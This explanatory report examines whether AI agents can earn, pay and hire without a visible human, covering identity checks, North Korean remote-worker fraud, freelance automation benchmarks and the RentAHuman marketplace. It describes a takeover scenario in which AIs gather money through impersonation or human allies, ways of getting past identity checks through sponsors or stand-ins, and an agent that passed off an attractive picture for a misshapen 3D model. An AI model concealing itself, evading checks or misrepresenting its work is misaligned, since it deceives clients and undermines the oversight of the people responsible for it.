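# Can AI agents already act in the economy without a visible human, and what would change if they did?

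## What a faceless economic actor is, and what the argument claims

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions such as sending messages, buying things or signing up for services. Much trade now happens entirely online. Remote contractors deliver files to clients they never meet, and shops sell to customers they know only by a login. Some writers argue that an AI agent could take the human's place in such dealings and earn, pay, hire and own property without anyone noticing. Others reply that these online systems require a legal name at the points that matter, so an agent still needs a person to provide one. The dispute is about both what AI can do and what banks, shops and platforms require of their users.

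Buying a web address shows how little the two sides of an ordinary online deal learn about each other. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) follows an invented entrepreneur, Sam, as he buys one from a registrar, a company that sells web addresses. Sam searches the registrar's website for an available name, creates an account with an email address and a password, and enters his contact details, his credit card number and a code sent to his phone. The registrar now knows that the card works and that somebody received the code, but it has not seen Sam's face or heard his voice, and it cannot tell whether he filled in the form himself. Sam knows the registrar's trading name, the price and whatever else is on the website, and he has probably not dealt with any employee.

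This is a faceless transaction, meaning a deal in which neither side sees or speaks to an identifiable human on the other. If an agent had filled in Sam's form, two more roles would matter. The agent's principal is the person or company that it acts for and that answers for what it does. A sponsor is a person or company that lends software its name, account, signature or legal status. Sam would be both if he sent an agent to buy the address with his own card. Someone who lets an agent use a bank account, but neither directs it nor expects to answer for it, is a sponsor but not the principal.

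A delegated agent acts openly for a known principal. The registrar knows that Sam's software is placing the order and that Sam will pay. A concealed agent is mistaken for a human by its counterpart. Sam may still be its principal, but the registrar thinks it is dealing with Sam in person. An ownerless agent has no person who directs it or answers for it. The legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen imagined an extreme case, a company that keeps operating with no people in it. An agent can be both concealed and ownerless. Much of the alarm about AI in the economy concerns such agents, but most of the evidence concerns agents with a principal close by.

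### From an unseen face to a missing name

Put as a series of steps, the argument that software can already act alone runs as follows.

1. People complete many jobs, purchases and contracts without seeing or speaking to a human on the other side.
2. In such a deal each side judges the other by what arrives through the screen: messages, files, form entries and money.
3. AI agents can produce all of these well enough for the deal to go through.
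4. The other side therefore has no ready way, and often no reason, to find out whether a human is there.
5. So software can earn, pay, hire and own through these systems as they stand.

The weak claim, which is the argument's first step, is that many transactions can go through without anyone seeing a human. Sam's purchase shows that such transactions exist, and anyone who shops online has made dozens of them. The strong claim, which is the conclusion read strictly, is that software can use these systems as they are, without having a sponsor, using a false identity or defeating any check.

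The problem is in the second step. The registrar relies on checks that other firms made earlier, as well as on what arrives through the screen. It doesn't ask Sam for a passport because the bank that issued Sam's card has already tied the card to a person. Banks have a duty to establish who their customers are, through what the industry calls know-your-customer (KYC) checks. If Sam pays with a stolen card or uses the address for fraud, an investigator can start from the card and the phone number and work back to a name. Not seeing Sam's face in one conversation is therefore different from Sam having no name, which would mean that nobody along the whole chain could say whom to bill, tax or sue. States have long insisted on names for these purposes. The Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames on its population in the fourth century BCE.

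Recent statements of the argument often leave open which claim they make. A 2026 Fortune article that urges Delaware to create a legal home for AI agents says that "Autonomous commerce is possible with today's technology." It also warns that without such a home, the activity will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. That warning counts against the strong claim, at least for ordinary American systems, because an agent that could already use those systems anonymously would have less reason to seek anonymous ones.

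Three separate tests apply to each function, whether it is working, hiring, paying, contracting or running a business. The admission test is whether the system's rules allow software and its checks let it through. A service with an API, an interface that programs use directly, may pass, but one that opens with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, fails. The ability test is whether current software can do the job once it is inside. The backing test is whether a human still stands behind the software with a name, an account or money. The strong claim requires that software be let in and be able to do the job, with no human behind it.

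An experiment by a small company shows why an agent's ability and its human backing need separate tests. In *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs describes building an agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and telling it to grow a business as much as possible over 24 hours. The agent had a computer with full administrator rights, an email address, a phone app already on sale in Apple's App Store, a checking account with $250 in it and a virtual Visa card loaded with $100. It made 1,129 tool calls, which are actions such as running a command or opening a page. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue, while the balance fell from $350 to $250.50. (The company reports a larger loss, $447.) A single one-day run, reported on the company's own blog, is thin evidence about ability. It is better evidence about backing, because the people at Bottleneck Labs supplied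 the bank account, the card and the app before the run began.

### How the idea developed

*The Last Invention of Man* (Nautilus, 2017), a fictional account by the physicist Max Tegmark, gives an early and detailed picture of software that earns money through faceless work. A secretive team called the Omegas has built a powerful AI, Prometheus, and first uses it to make money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where anonymous workers are paid for small tasks such as transcribing audio or classifying images. Prometheus can do about half the categories of task acceptably. For each of these, it writes a program that does only that kind of task, and the Omegas run the programs on machines rented from Amazon's cloud division. Every dollar they spend on machines earns them more than two. Clients pay after about eight hours and the team spends the earnings on more machines, so the money doubles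 three times a day until income levels off at about $1 million a day. Beyond that, the team would run short of tasks and draw attention.

Tegmark wrote of the chores that "If you did them well, nobody would know that you were an AI." This takes the argument as far as its fourth step. But the programs get onto the marketplace only through thousands of accounts that the Omegas had opened over the preceding months in the names of fictitious people. When the team moves on to selling films, humans again handle any contact with the law or the press. They set up shell companies, buy advertising, recruit staff and hire spokespeople to repeat a cover story. Prometheus itself has no internet connection. Tegmark's story is about concealed agents with a principal and many false identities, and it doesn't support the idea that software could manage without them.

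In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky drops the helpful team and asks whether hostile AI systems with no bodies and only human-level skills could still overpower humanity. Much of his answer is economic. He supposes an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, and estimates that training it takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations and running it takes about 10^14 per second. The computation used for training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could instead use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The copies could do paid work and trade in financial markets, then use the proceeds to rent more computers for more copies.

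The practical objection is that a program cannot walk into a bank or a data centre, and Karnofsky addresses it mostly in footnotes. He writes that AIs could rent hardware through human allies or by impersonating a customer, since customers generally don't have to show up in person to rent server time from Amazon. Human allies could make purchases and sign contracts, or an AI could sign an agreement digitally and send the funds from a bank account or in cryptocurrency. In this report's terms, a human ally is a sponsor and an impersonated customer is a false identity. Karnofsky takes the bank account for granted. He counts the sponsor as an advantage, because a base that officially belonged to a human would be very hard for the authorities to detect.

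This does not weaken Karnofsky's argument that AIs could gather resources, since a borrowed name would serve that purpose as well as their own. But to rebut him, a sceptic has to show that names are hard to borrow or fake, not just that banks ask for them. How hard this is depends more on people and how well firms check them than on software.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, turned the idea into a test. In 1950 Alan Turing had proposed judging a machine by whether a person conversing with it in writing could tell it from a human. Suleyman's replacement, reported in June 2023 in Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated*, was to give an AI $100,000 and see whether it could turn the money into $1 million by inventing a product, planning an online business, finding manufacturers and selling the product. He expected an AI to pass within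 two years. According to Information Age's *A new Turing Test should see if AI can make money*, he was optimistic because he thought most of the world's GDP passes in some way through screens that an AI can use.

That claim is about ability, and it may be fair. It does not cover permission, since a company may forbid software from using a screen that software is able to operate. Suleyman still expected a small team of human managers to oversee, double-check and implement. A year later, Fortune (2024) put software controlling a bank account first in its list of what passing the test would entail, though the test does not specify whose account.

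Early attempts fell well short. In March 2023 the writer Jackson Fall gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, a budget of $100 and the role of an entrepreneur. According to Information Age, the model's instructions were to buy a cheap web address and set up a site with links to environmentally friendly products. Fall carried out the instructions himself. A year after Suleyman's proposal, Imad Riachi, whose start-up Honu builds software to coordinate agents inside companies, predicted to Sifted that the first fully autonomous profitable business would appear within a year, probably as a small online shop.

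Suleyman's two years ran out in mid-2025. The closest thing to an ongoing test of his idea is *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from Andon Labs, the company behind an AI-run shop in San Francisco. AIs come up with their own businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. Eight of the shops it lists, including one for same-day funeral programmes, had together made eleven sales and lost $1,142. Agents of this kind can get a shop online, which would have sounded far-fetched in 2017. Finding customers looks much harder, and on these figures they are far from making $1 million.

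### The case that software cannot get in alone

The opposing view is at least as old. Between 2011 and 2013, Alexander Kruel interviewed a range of people about the risks of AI, in a series that the discussion forum LessWrong lists as *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*. In the comments, readers argued over an AI that grows rich, hires human proxies and slowly buys influence. One commenter accepted that such an AI might earn money but doubted that it could do much with it. The commenter argued that nobody can simply build a huge company on fake identities or a front man, because running a company with real people takes practical knowledge, constant feedback and above all time. The commenter also argued that an AI could not build a new Intel or Apple over several years without its creators noticing.

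The commenter assumed that an AI's creators could read its plans in its code, but nobody can read a large language model's plans that way. The point about companies has held up better. Each employee, supplier, landlord and bank may want to know who is in charge, so a false identity that works for one small job becomes harder to maintain as the operation grows. This objection is strongest against the new Intel and has little force against a lone freelance account or a shop with four sales.

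Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino made the modern version of the case in January 2025. They believe that agents can in theory act as independent participants in markets, and they want that to happen, but they complain that today's online systems were designed for people. They examine four areas: how a buyer finds out that a service exists, how a service establishes who is asking and what they may do, the interfaces customers use, and payment.

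In Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino's example, Sam needs more than a web address to sell his software. He also needs rented servers, a website builder, analytics tools and a way to take payments. Each supplier requires a new account and some proof of identity. Even where a supplier offers an API, Sam must first get access through a web form made for humans. Many sign-up pages have CAPTCHAs and other defences against bots. Verification by phone code requires a phone. Stricter checks require government documents or biometric data such as a fingerprint, and some high-stakes operations require a visit in person. An agent has no body to scan and no government documents. In their view, defences that once kept out malicious programs now keep out legitimate ones too.

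The paper mixes two kinds of obstacle, however, and only one bears on the strong claim. The other is speed, which takes up much of the paper. Agents might appear and disappear thousands of times a second, while even an automated system for issuing security certificates takes minutes. Limits on how often a program may call a service are suited to human developers. Web pages spread information over many screens, though a program could take it in all at once. These problems would hamper a swarm of short-lived agents trading in milliseconds, but would hardly affect a single agent that wants one web address and can wait an hour for it. The paper describes the existing ways of finding services as accessible to agents, though inefficient and cumbersome.

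Patience does not help an agent with identity checks. Software has become much better at using web pages since early 2025, and an agent may now solve a puzzle that would have stopped earlier ones. But an agent that solves a CAPTCHA has defeated a check, and one that types in the code from Sam's phone has used Sam as a sponsor. In both cases the purchase goes through, but the strong claim fails. Better models can change the result of the ability test, but the results of the other two tests depend on what each platform asks for, when it asks, and how carefully it checks the reply.

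## Getting remote work without being seen

Work is the easiest economic function to imagine software taking over, because a remote worker and a client exchange little except messages, files and money. But a worker goes through several steps before being paid, and some require showing a face or giving a legal name. A freelance contract on a marketplace such as Upwork or Fiverr usually involves fewer checks than a salaried job, but the steps come in much the same order.

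| Step | Does anyone see a person? | Does the step require a legal name? |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Rarely | Often on a freelance marketplace, which may ask for an identity document |
| Application | No | It carries a name, but usually nobody checks it |
| Interview | Usually, by video, for a salaried job; a small freelance job may skip it | No, though the name has to fit the face and the story |
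| Identity and tax papers | Sometimes, in person or by video | Yes |
| Delivery | No | No, but a salaried worker may need an address for a company laptop |
| Pay | No | Yes, if the money goes to a bank account |

An employer can learn very little from an application about who wrote it. According to ITPro's *Fake IT worker schemes are ramping up*, impostors send as many as 60 applications a day, and one group invented at least 22 people and applied in their names through sites including LinkedIn and Upwork. Chatbots now write fluent letters for people who speak poor English, so applying would hardly slow an AI agent down.

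The interview is often the first time an employer sees a candidate. Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, told ITPro that deepfakes, which put a false face on live video, have become highly convincing, whereas the public tools of two years ago looked like toy filters. ESET sells security products, so he has some reason to stress the danger, but other evidence also suggests that a video call is a weak check. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a candidate who applied in June 2025 to Nisos, a company that investigates this kind of fraud. The candidate's eyes moved across the screen as if reading, and Nisos concluded that an AI tool was supplying the answers. To make sure, the interviewers went beyond questions about the job, which a less experienced employer might not have done, and asked about damage from a recent hurricane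 that they had made up. The candidate, who claimed to live in Florida, described a little bad weather and showed no surprise at the question.

Salaried work in the United States requires the strictest paperwork. The employer completes Form I-9, which requires someone to examine the new hire's proof of identity and right to work, in person or through a government-approved remote procedure. Some employers also use E-Verify, which compares the form with government records. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advises employers to accept documents that look valid, and warns that demanding more than the rules require can break anti-discrimination law. This makes the check weak against a stolen identity, because the documents describe a real American who has the right to work. Independent contractors don't complete Form I-9, but an American client or platform will normally ask them for a taxpayer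 number.

After that, the worker can go unseen again. A freelancer sends files, and the client only needs to know whether they are good. A salaried worker often receives a company laptop by post, which requires a street address and someone to open the parcel. Getting paid links the worker to a name again, because the bank should have checked who owns the receiving account. Cryptocurrency may avoid the bank, but asking for it can make a client suspicious.

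### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea has tested nearly all of these checks on a large scale. Its government deploys skilled IT workers who get remote jobs with foreign companies under false identities, and it reportedly keeps most of their wages. *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, a Treasury Department press release from March 2026, estimates that the schemes brought in nearly $800 million in 2024. (DPRK is the country's official abbreviation.) The release does not explain the estimate, which covers only that year, although Holland & Knight gives it as an annual rate. Even if the estimate is well off, it could still represent a very large number of pay cheques.

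In a Massachusetts case, a group used the stolen identities of more than 80 Americans to get remote jobs at more than 100 US companies, many of them in the Fortune 500, from about 2021 to October 2024. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* reports that the scheme generated more than $5 million in revenue and cost the companies at least $3 million, mostly for lawyers and network repairs. Two New Jersey men, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, pleaded guilty to helping run it. In April 2026 the department announced prison sentences of nine years for Kejia Wang and seven years and eight months for Zhenxing Wang.

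Investigators have also targeted laptop farms, which are homes or offices where a helper keeps the laptops that employers send out, so that a worker overseas appears to be in the United States. On 30 June 2025, the Justice Department announced a set of coordinated actions, including searches of 29 known or suspected farms in 16 states. The FBI carried out 21 of them between 10 and 17 June and seized about 137 laptops. The remaining eight searches appear to date from October 2024. One helper can support a large operation. In an earlier case, the FBI took more than 90 laptops from the home of an American woman named Chapman, whose operation had brought in more than $17 million in three years (The Hacker News, 2025).

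These cases leave little doubt that employers will pay people they have misidentified. The workers in the Massachusetts case drew regular salaries and had access to their employers' systems, which goes well beyond completing one anonymous task. In a separate indictment in Georgia, prosecutors allege that a North Korean using a stolen identity worked for a blockchain company in Atlanta from about December 2020 and stole roughly $740,000 in virtual currency from it in March 2022. If so, his false identity held up for more than a year. They also allege that a second impostor, employed by a company in Serbia, recommended a third, whom the company then hired. If that is right, a colleague's recommendation helped establish another false identity, even though such identities are supposed to become harder to keep up as more people deal with them.

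The workers in these cases relied heavily on other people. Kejia Wang supervised at least five other helpers in the United States, who together kept hundreds of company computers in their homes. He and Zhenxing Wang set up shell companies to make the workers seem to belong to legitimate American firms, and opened accounts that received millions of dollars. The two men and four other helpers earned nearly $700,000, or about 14% of the scheme's $5 million. That is a rough market price for a sponsor's address, account and company name. The FBI (2025) warned that some of the Americans who give these workers a US address for their equipment do so unwittingly.

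On 31 July 2026, eleven governments issued a joint warning, the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie lists them as the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The alert describes stand-ins who supply images of their identity documents, open accounts on work platforms, attend interviews and sometimes meet the client in person. Other people let the workers use their bank accounts for part of the pay. The workers therefore got through the checks by using other people as well as forged papers.

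Court cases may exaggerate how much help is necessary. American prosecutors can most easily arrest people in the United States, so a scheme with no helpers there is less likely to appear in a Justice Department press release. Freelancers also have less need for a company laptop. The Treasury's release describes a group of North Koreans in Laos who did freelance IT work from at least 2023, apparently without a laptop farm. Even so, their leader arranged several dozen payments, totaling more than $70,000, with one outside helper and worked with another to develop freelance contracts. Freelancing seems to reduce the number of helpers a scheme needs, but not to eliminate the need for them.

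An AI agent would be at a disadvantage to these workers, who have faces, hands and some kind of legal existence. But AI already does part of what the schemes once needed people for. At Nisos, a human sat in front of the camera while software apparently supplied the words. Holland & Knight reports that such workers often hold several full-time jobs at once and use AI to complete the work. When software does most of a job, the person on the payroll has become its sponsor, and the employer may not know.

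Moore recommends telling applicants early that they will have to meet someone in person. This would stop an agent with no human helper and make it harder for a worker in Pyongyang to get hired. It would be less effective against an applicant who sends a stand-in, because the meeting shows only that a suitable person exists, and someone or something else can do the work afterwards. A digital proof of being human would have the same weakness.

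### Whether software can do the work

North Korea's workers are skilled programmers, and an agent that took over one of their identities would still have to satisfy the employer. The most direct evidence on whether agents could do so comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI agents on freelance projects that professionals had already completed. The researchers came mainly from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers.

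The researchers began with Upwork's 64 categories of work and removed those that didn't suit a standard test, which left 43. They posted a job in each and bought samples of past work from 358 freelancers, at an average of $41 a project. The freelancers had done an average of 89 earlier jobs on the platform. After checking 550 projects and adding some from elsewhere, the researchers kept 240, from 23 of Upwork's categories. These projects include architectural plans, animated advertisements, sound effects, data analysis and small web games. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the whole set was worth about $144,000.

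Each project has a written brief, the files needed to carry it out and the professional's finished work. The agent gets the brief and the files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. A majority settles the verdict, and the main score follows directly:

automation rate = projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's ÷ all projects attempted

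The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. The researchers did not give them a detailed checklist, because in early trials work could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. Their standard is probably stricter than the market's, since a client on a small budget might accept something worse than a seasoned freelancer's work if it were cheap enough. But evaluators took only 11.4 minutes on average, so they may have passed work with mistakes that a client would find when building from a floor plan.

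When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of projects. Those projects were worth $1,720, about 1.2% of the total value, so it did better on cheaper jobs. Many failures were crude. Agents delivered corrupt files, eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes, and 3D views of a house whose appearance changed from one picture to the next.

Those scores are now out of date. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% in the ranking of 10 November 2026, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%. The best score has grown more than sixteenfold in about thirteen months, doubling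 roughly every three months. That pace can't last long, since two more doublings would take the score past 100%.

The November figures come from a secondary report, and the top score comes from a single model that scored almost twice as high as the next. With 240 projects, chance alone could shift a score of 41% by about six points in either direction. Better models are only part of the reason for the rise, because the test set-up also changed. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that an agent could spend up to $30 on each project at launch. By July the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, and an agent had up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised each draft, and the first revised it until the second approved it or the money ran out. These changes don't make the later scores unfair, because somebody who wanted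 to earn money with an agent would also give it good tools.

An agent that earns its own income also has to cover the cost of its failures. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950 at a success rate of 15.8%, while the average project paid about $630. The $950 figure is an upper limit, because the organisers set the budget so that few projects would reach it. At a success rate of 41.3%, the same spending would mean about $360 per success, which leaves a profit on the average project but a loss on the median one. An agent could lower its cost per success by avoiding the jobs it does badly, if it could tell which they were.

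The length of a job is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. The Center for AI Safety found in July that agents did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. They failed at some short jobs, such as transcribing music or testing a game in real time, but finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours. Agents have done best at audio, image-making, report writing, and finding and organising data. The hardest projects for them involve many files that must be consistent with each other, such as a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side.

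Agents are also poor judges of finished work. In July the researchers tested an AI judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had passed 6.25%. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and deliver a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. The 3D model was crude and misshapen, so GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. The problem was visible only in the 3D file, so a hurried client who didn't open it might well have paid for the work.

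### Finding a client and keeping the account

A high score on the index would still not mean that an agent could make a living as a freelancer. The index leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring, or that depend on a team, such as project management. It also leaves out physical work and work whose results take months to appear, such as improving a site's position in search results. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores on this and two similar tests to rise along with AI's practical usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not show that AI can take over a whole profession.

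The index also doesn't test whether agents can get hired. Every agent receives a complete brief and all the files it needs, chosen by a professional who has already finished the job. A freelancer has to find the client, agree a price and discover what the client left out of the brief. Andon Labs' AI-run shops also had difficulty finding customers.

A new agent on a freelance platform would have no job history or ratings, which used to matter a lot but may now matter slightly less. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, a freelancer's profile, education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting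 who would get hired in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. The hourly rate became more useful, and clients moved towards cheaper workers.

An agent with low costs and no reputation would benefit only a little from that shift. After a fall of 7.8%, a good record still has most of its predictive value. Total demand in the same categories also fell by about 7%, so there was less work to compete for. A very low price can also count against a newcomer, since the eleven governments tell clients to be wary of anyone who offers to work below the market rate. Renting an established freelancer's account, as ITPro reports one North Korean group has done, would solve the reputation problem and also give the agent a sponsor.

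Keeping an account may be harder for software than opening one. The FBI alert urges platforms to examine identity documents more strictly, require in-person interviews and flag suspicious accounts. The warning signs include unusually long logins, unnaturally long working hours, and access from different internet addresses within a short time. The governments had teams of North Koreans in mind, but an agent working through the night from rented servers could easily show all three. A human freelancer who let an agent run an account overnight might also be flagged, despite having no intention of deceiving anybody.

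An agent would not need to pass as a person if it could sell its work while disclosing that it is software. Whether it may do that on Upwork or Fiverr depends on each company's terms for automated accounts, regardless of how well it scores on the Remote Labor Index. An agent can work on a platform that forbids such accounts only by hiding what it is. If the platform allows them, the agent can compete openly on price and quality, but the platform still needs to know whom to pay and who will refund the client when the work is bad.

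## Software that hires people through gig platforms

North Korea's remote workers relied on helpers who lent them an address, a bank account or a face. An AI agent that could hire people online could pay for similar help, and for ordinary errands such as photographing a shopfront or collecting a parcel. Hiring looks easier for software than getting hired, because workers usually care more about whether a client will pay than about who the client is.

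The most direct test so far is RentAHuman, a marketplace meant to let AI agents hire people for tasks that require a body. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched it in early February 2026. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, Liteplo built the site in a day and a half with AI writing the code. The site is designed to be used by programs, so an agent doesn't have to pass as a person.

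### How a program places a job

Suppose Sam, the entrepreneur who bought a web address, has an agent that needs a photo of a shopfront in another city. The agent can reach RentAHuman through the platform's API or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside services. Judging by API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, a July 2026 profile of the API, and RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, the job would then go through five steps.

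1. Search. The agent asks for people with a certain skill, location and hourly rate, and gets back a list of profiles.
2. Post. It books one of them directly or publishes a job, which the site calls a bounty. The post gives the price, the number of workers wanted and the proof that the client expects, such as a photo.
3. Fund. The agent picks an applicant and puts the fee in escrow, which means that a third party holds the money until the job is finished. It can pay by card or in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar.
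4. Proof. The worker goes to the shop, takes the photo and uploads it.
5. Release. The agent approves the photo and the money goes to the worker.

Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* explains that the platform adds 18% to the client's bill, so a $100 job costs Sam $118 and the worker receives the full $100. Sam doesn't have to do anything while the five steps run, but he has to open the account, give the agent its key and supply the money beforehand. He can also limit how much the agent may spend.

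Software is most likely to fail at approving the work. A worker could send an old or AI-generated photo, and the agent would have to notice. In the Center for AI Safety's July test, an AI judge accepted nearly three times as many freelance projects as human evaluators did, so an agent that approved work would probably pay for some bad work.

Several smaller services copy the arrangement. Glama, a directory of tools for AI agents, lists one that uses Russian-speaking workers, charges clients a 20% fee, and pays the workers only after the agent approves the result. ReverseCentaur, also listed on Glama, lets the agent message the worker and enforces a minimum price.

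Software has been hiring people through gig platforms for about twenty years. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where Tegmark's fictional AI earned its first money as a worker, a client's program could publish thousands of small tasks through an API, collect the answers and approve payment without a person looking at any of them. Amazon opened the marketplace in 2005 and plans to close it on 30 September 2026. At its peak, it connected more than 500,000 workers with tasks that usually paid a few cents each, according to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*.

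Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026) makes the usual contrast between Mechanical Turk, where humans kept control, and RentAHuman, where AI gives the orders. The contrast has some merit. On Mechanical Turk, somebody at the client's company decided what the workers should do and wrote the instructions, and the program only passed them on. An AI agent can decide by itself that it needs a person, write the job description and choose who gets the work. How often that happens is hard to establish, because a platform's records show how a job was submitted but not whether a person or an AI thought of it.

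### Who sends the jobs

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, analysed the 303 jobs publicly visible on RentAHuman on 20 February 2026, the oldest of which dated from 5 February. The platform's server gives each job an identifier that depends on how the client logged in. Based on these identifiers, 204 jobs came through the website, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. The API and MCP, which the researchers call programmatic channels, together account for 99 jobs (32.7%), posted by only 28 accounts.

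Mehta and Deshkumar describe 32.7% as a lower bound on the share of jobs sent by software, because a bot operating an ordinary web browser would count as a website user. They may be right, but that doesn't mean an AI decided to post a third of the jobs. A person can write a job and send it with an API key. A person can also tell an AI assistant to find someone to photograph a glacier, and the post will look exactly like one an agent came up with on its own. The researchers accept that a human may have been behind any of these posts.

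The programmatic posts showed signs of automation. The median gap between them was four minutes, compared with about 34 minutes for posts made on the website. The busiest MCP account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, under three names, one of them "Claude". Many posts were near copies of each other. A person is unlikely to have typed all this by hand, but could have produced it with a simple script, which would post just as fast whether a person or an AI agent wrote the jobs.

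The best evidence that nobody was checking the job posts is a link that could not have worked. One system posted seven jobs that asked workers to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and send the answer to a web address. In at least one post the address was 127.0.0.1, which always refers to the computer using it, so a worker who followed the link would have reached their own machine instead of the client's. Mehta and Deshkumar see the link as part of a closed loop in which software collects the answers without human review. The link does suggest that software wrote the post, but it could not have delivered answers to the client.

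Other posts are harder to interpret. An account called "Cursor Agent", apparently an assistant inside the code editor Cursor, posted seven software and design jobs, perhaps without the programmer's knowledge. Another post offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with the explanation "I need a body." A third was for someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. It came through MCP, but it sounds much more like a person's request than a machine's.

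### What the jobs asked for

The two researchers each read all 303 posts without seeing the other's labels, and marked which ones raised a security concern. They disagreed on 24 posts, or 7.9%, and report a Cohen's kappa (κ) of 0.86. Kappa measures how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

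A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters when most posts are harmless. The researchers ended up flagging about 17% of posts, and two people who each flagged a random 17% would still agree 72% of the time. Mehta and Deshkumar agreed on 92%, which gives a κ of about 0.7. With 24 disagreements in 303 posts, κ for a yes-or-no label can't exceed about 0.84 whatever share the coders flag, so either the paper's κ of 0.86 or its count of 24 disagreements must be wrong. A κ of 0.7 still means the two mostly saw the same problems.

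They then sorted the worrying posts into six classes, with a reported κ of 0.81 for that step.

| Class of abuse | Posts | What the client wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | Someone to check a place, a fact or a person |
| Account fraud | 8 | New accounts with other companies |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Follows and comments from real people |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Sign-ups that earn a bonus |
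| Identity proxy | 4 | Someone to appear under another person's name |
| Getting past login checks | 1 | Help with one-time codes |

The posts under these labels vary widely in seriousness. The seven calls to the library make up more than half of the reconnaissance class, and the researchers also flagged the soft drink in Barcelona. The classes add up to 35 posts, but the researchers count 51 abusive posts when they test a filter and don't explain the difference. The $25 they give as the median price of the abuse is actually the median for all jobs on the site. The class medians ranged from $1 for a social media follow to $60 an hour for an identity proxy.

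Abuse also occurs on ordinary freelance marketplaces that weren't built for agents. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse such as mass account creation.

The identity proxies matter most to the wider question, even though there are only four of them. One client offered $60 an hour for a native English speaker to attend job interviews and team meetings under somebody else's professional profile. A related post from the same client drew 72 applications. The North Korean schemes recruited stand-ins of this sort too, and here a client was advertising for one on the open web. This particular post came through the website, so a human may well have written it, but an agent could have sent it through the API just as easily. An agent with money to spend might therefore hire its way past a check that it could not pass itself. (An application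 is not proof that anyone took the job.)

Workers could do 91.7% of the jobs remotely, although the site emphasises physical labour. Some clients evidently valued a person's accounts, phone number or nationality more than their ability to go somewhere in person.

Mehta and Deshkumar also tested whether simple screening would have caught the bad posts. Their seven rules look for:

- requests to create accounts
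- shared passwords
- contact or payment outside the platform
- help with login codes
- demands for confidentiality
- many places at a low price
- social media follows

Together the rules flagged 52 posts. The researchers had labelled 51 of them abusive, and the other was harmless. They report a false positive rate of under 2%, which is correct as a share of flagged posts, but the harmless post was 0.3% of all posts.

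The filter would almost certainly do worse in practice. The researchers wrote the rules after labelling the posts, then tested them on those same posts. After the rules caught two borderline posts, the researchers reconsidered both and counted them as abuse. Clients could also reword their requests to avoid the rules, as the researchers acknowledge. But the test still suggests that RentAHuman screened very little in its first weeks, when a post asking for 100 new accounts with shared passwords could stay up.

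### Sign-ups and paid work

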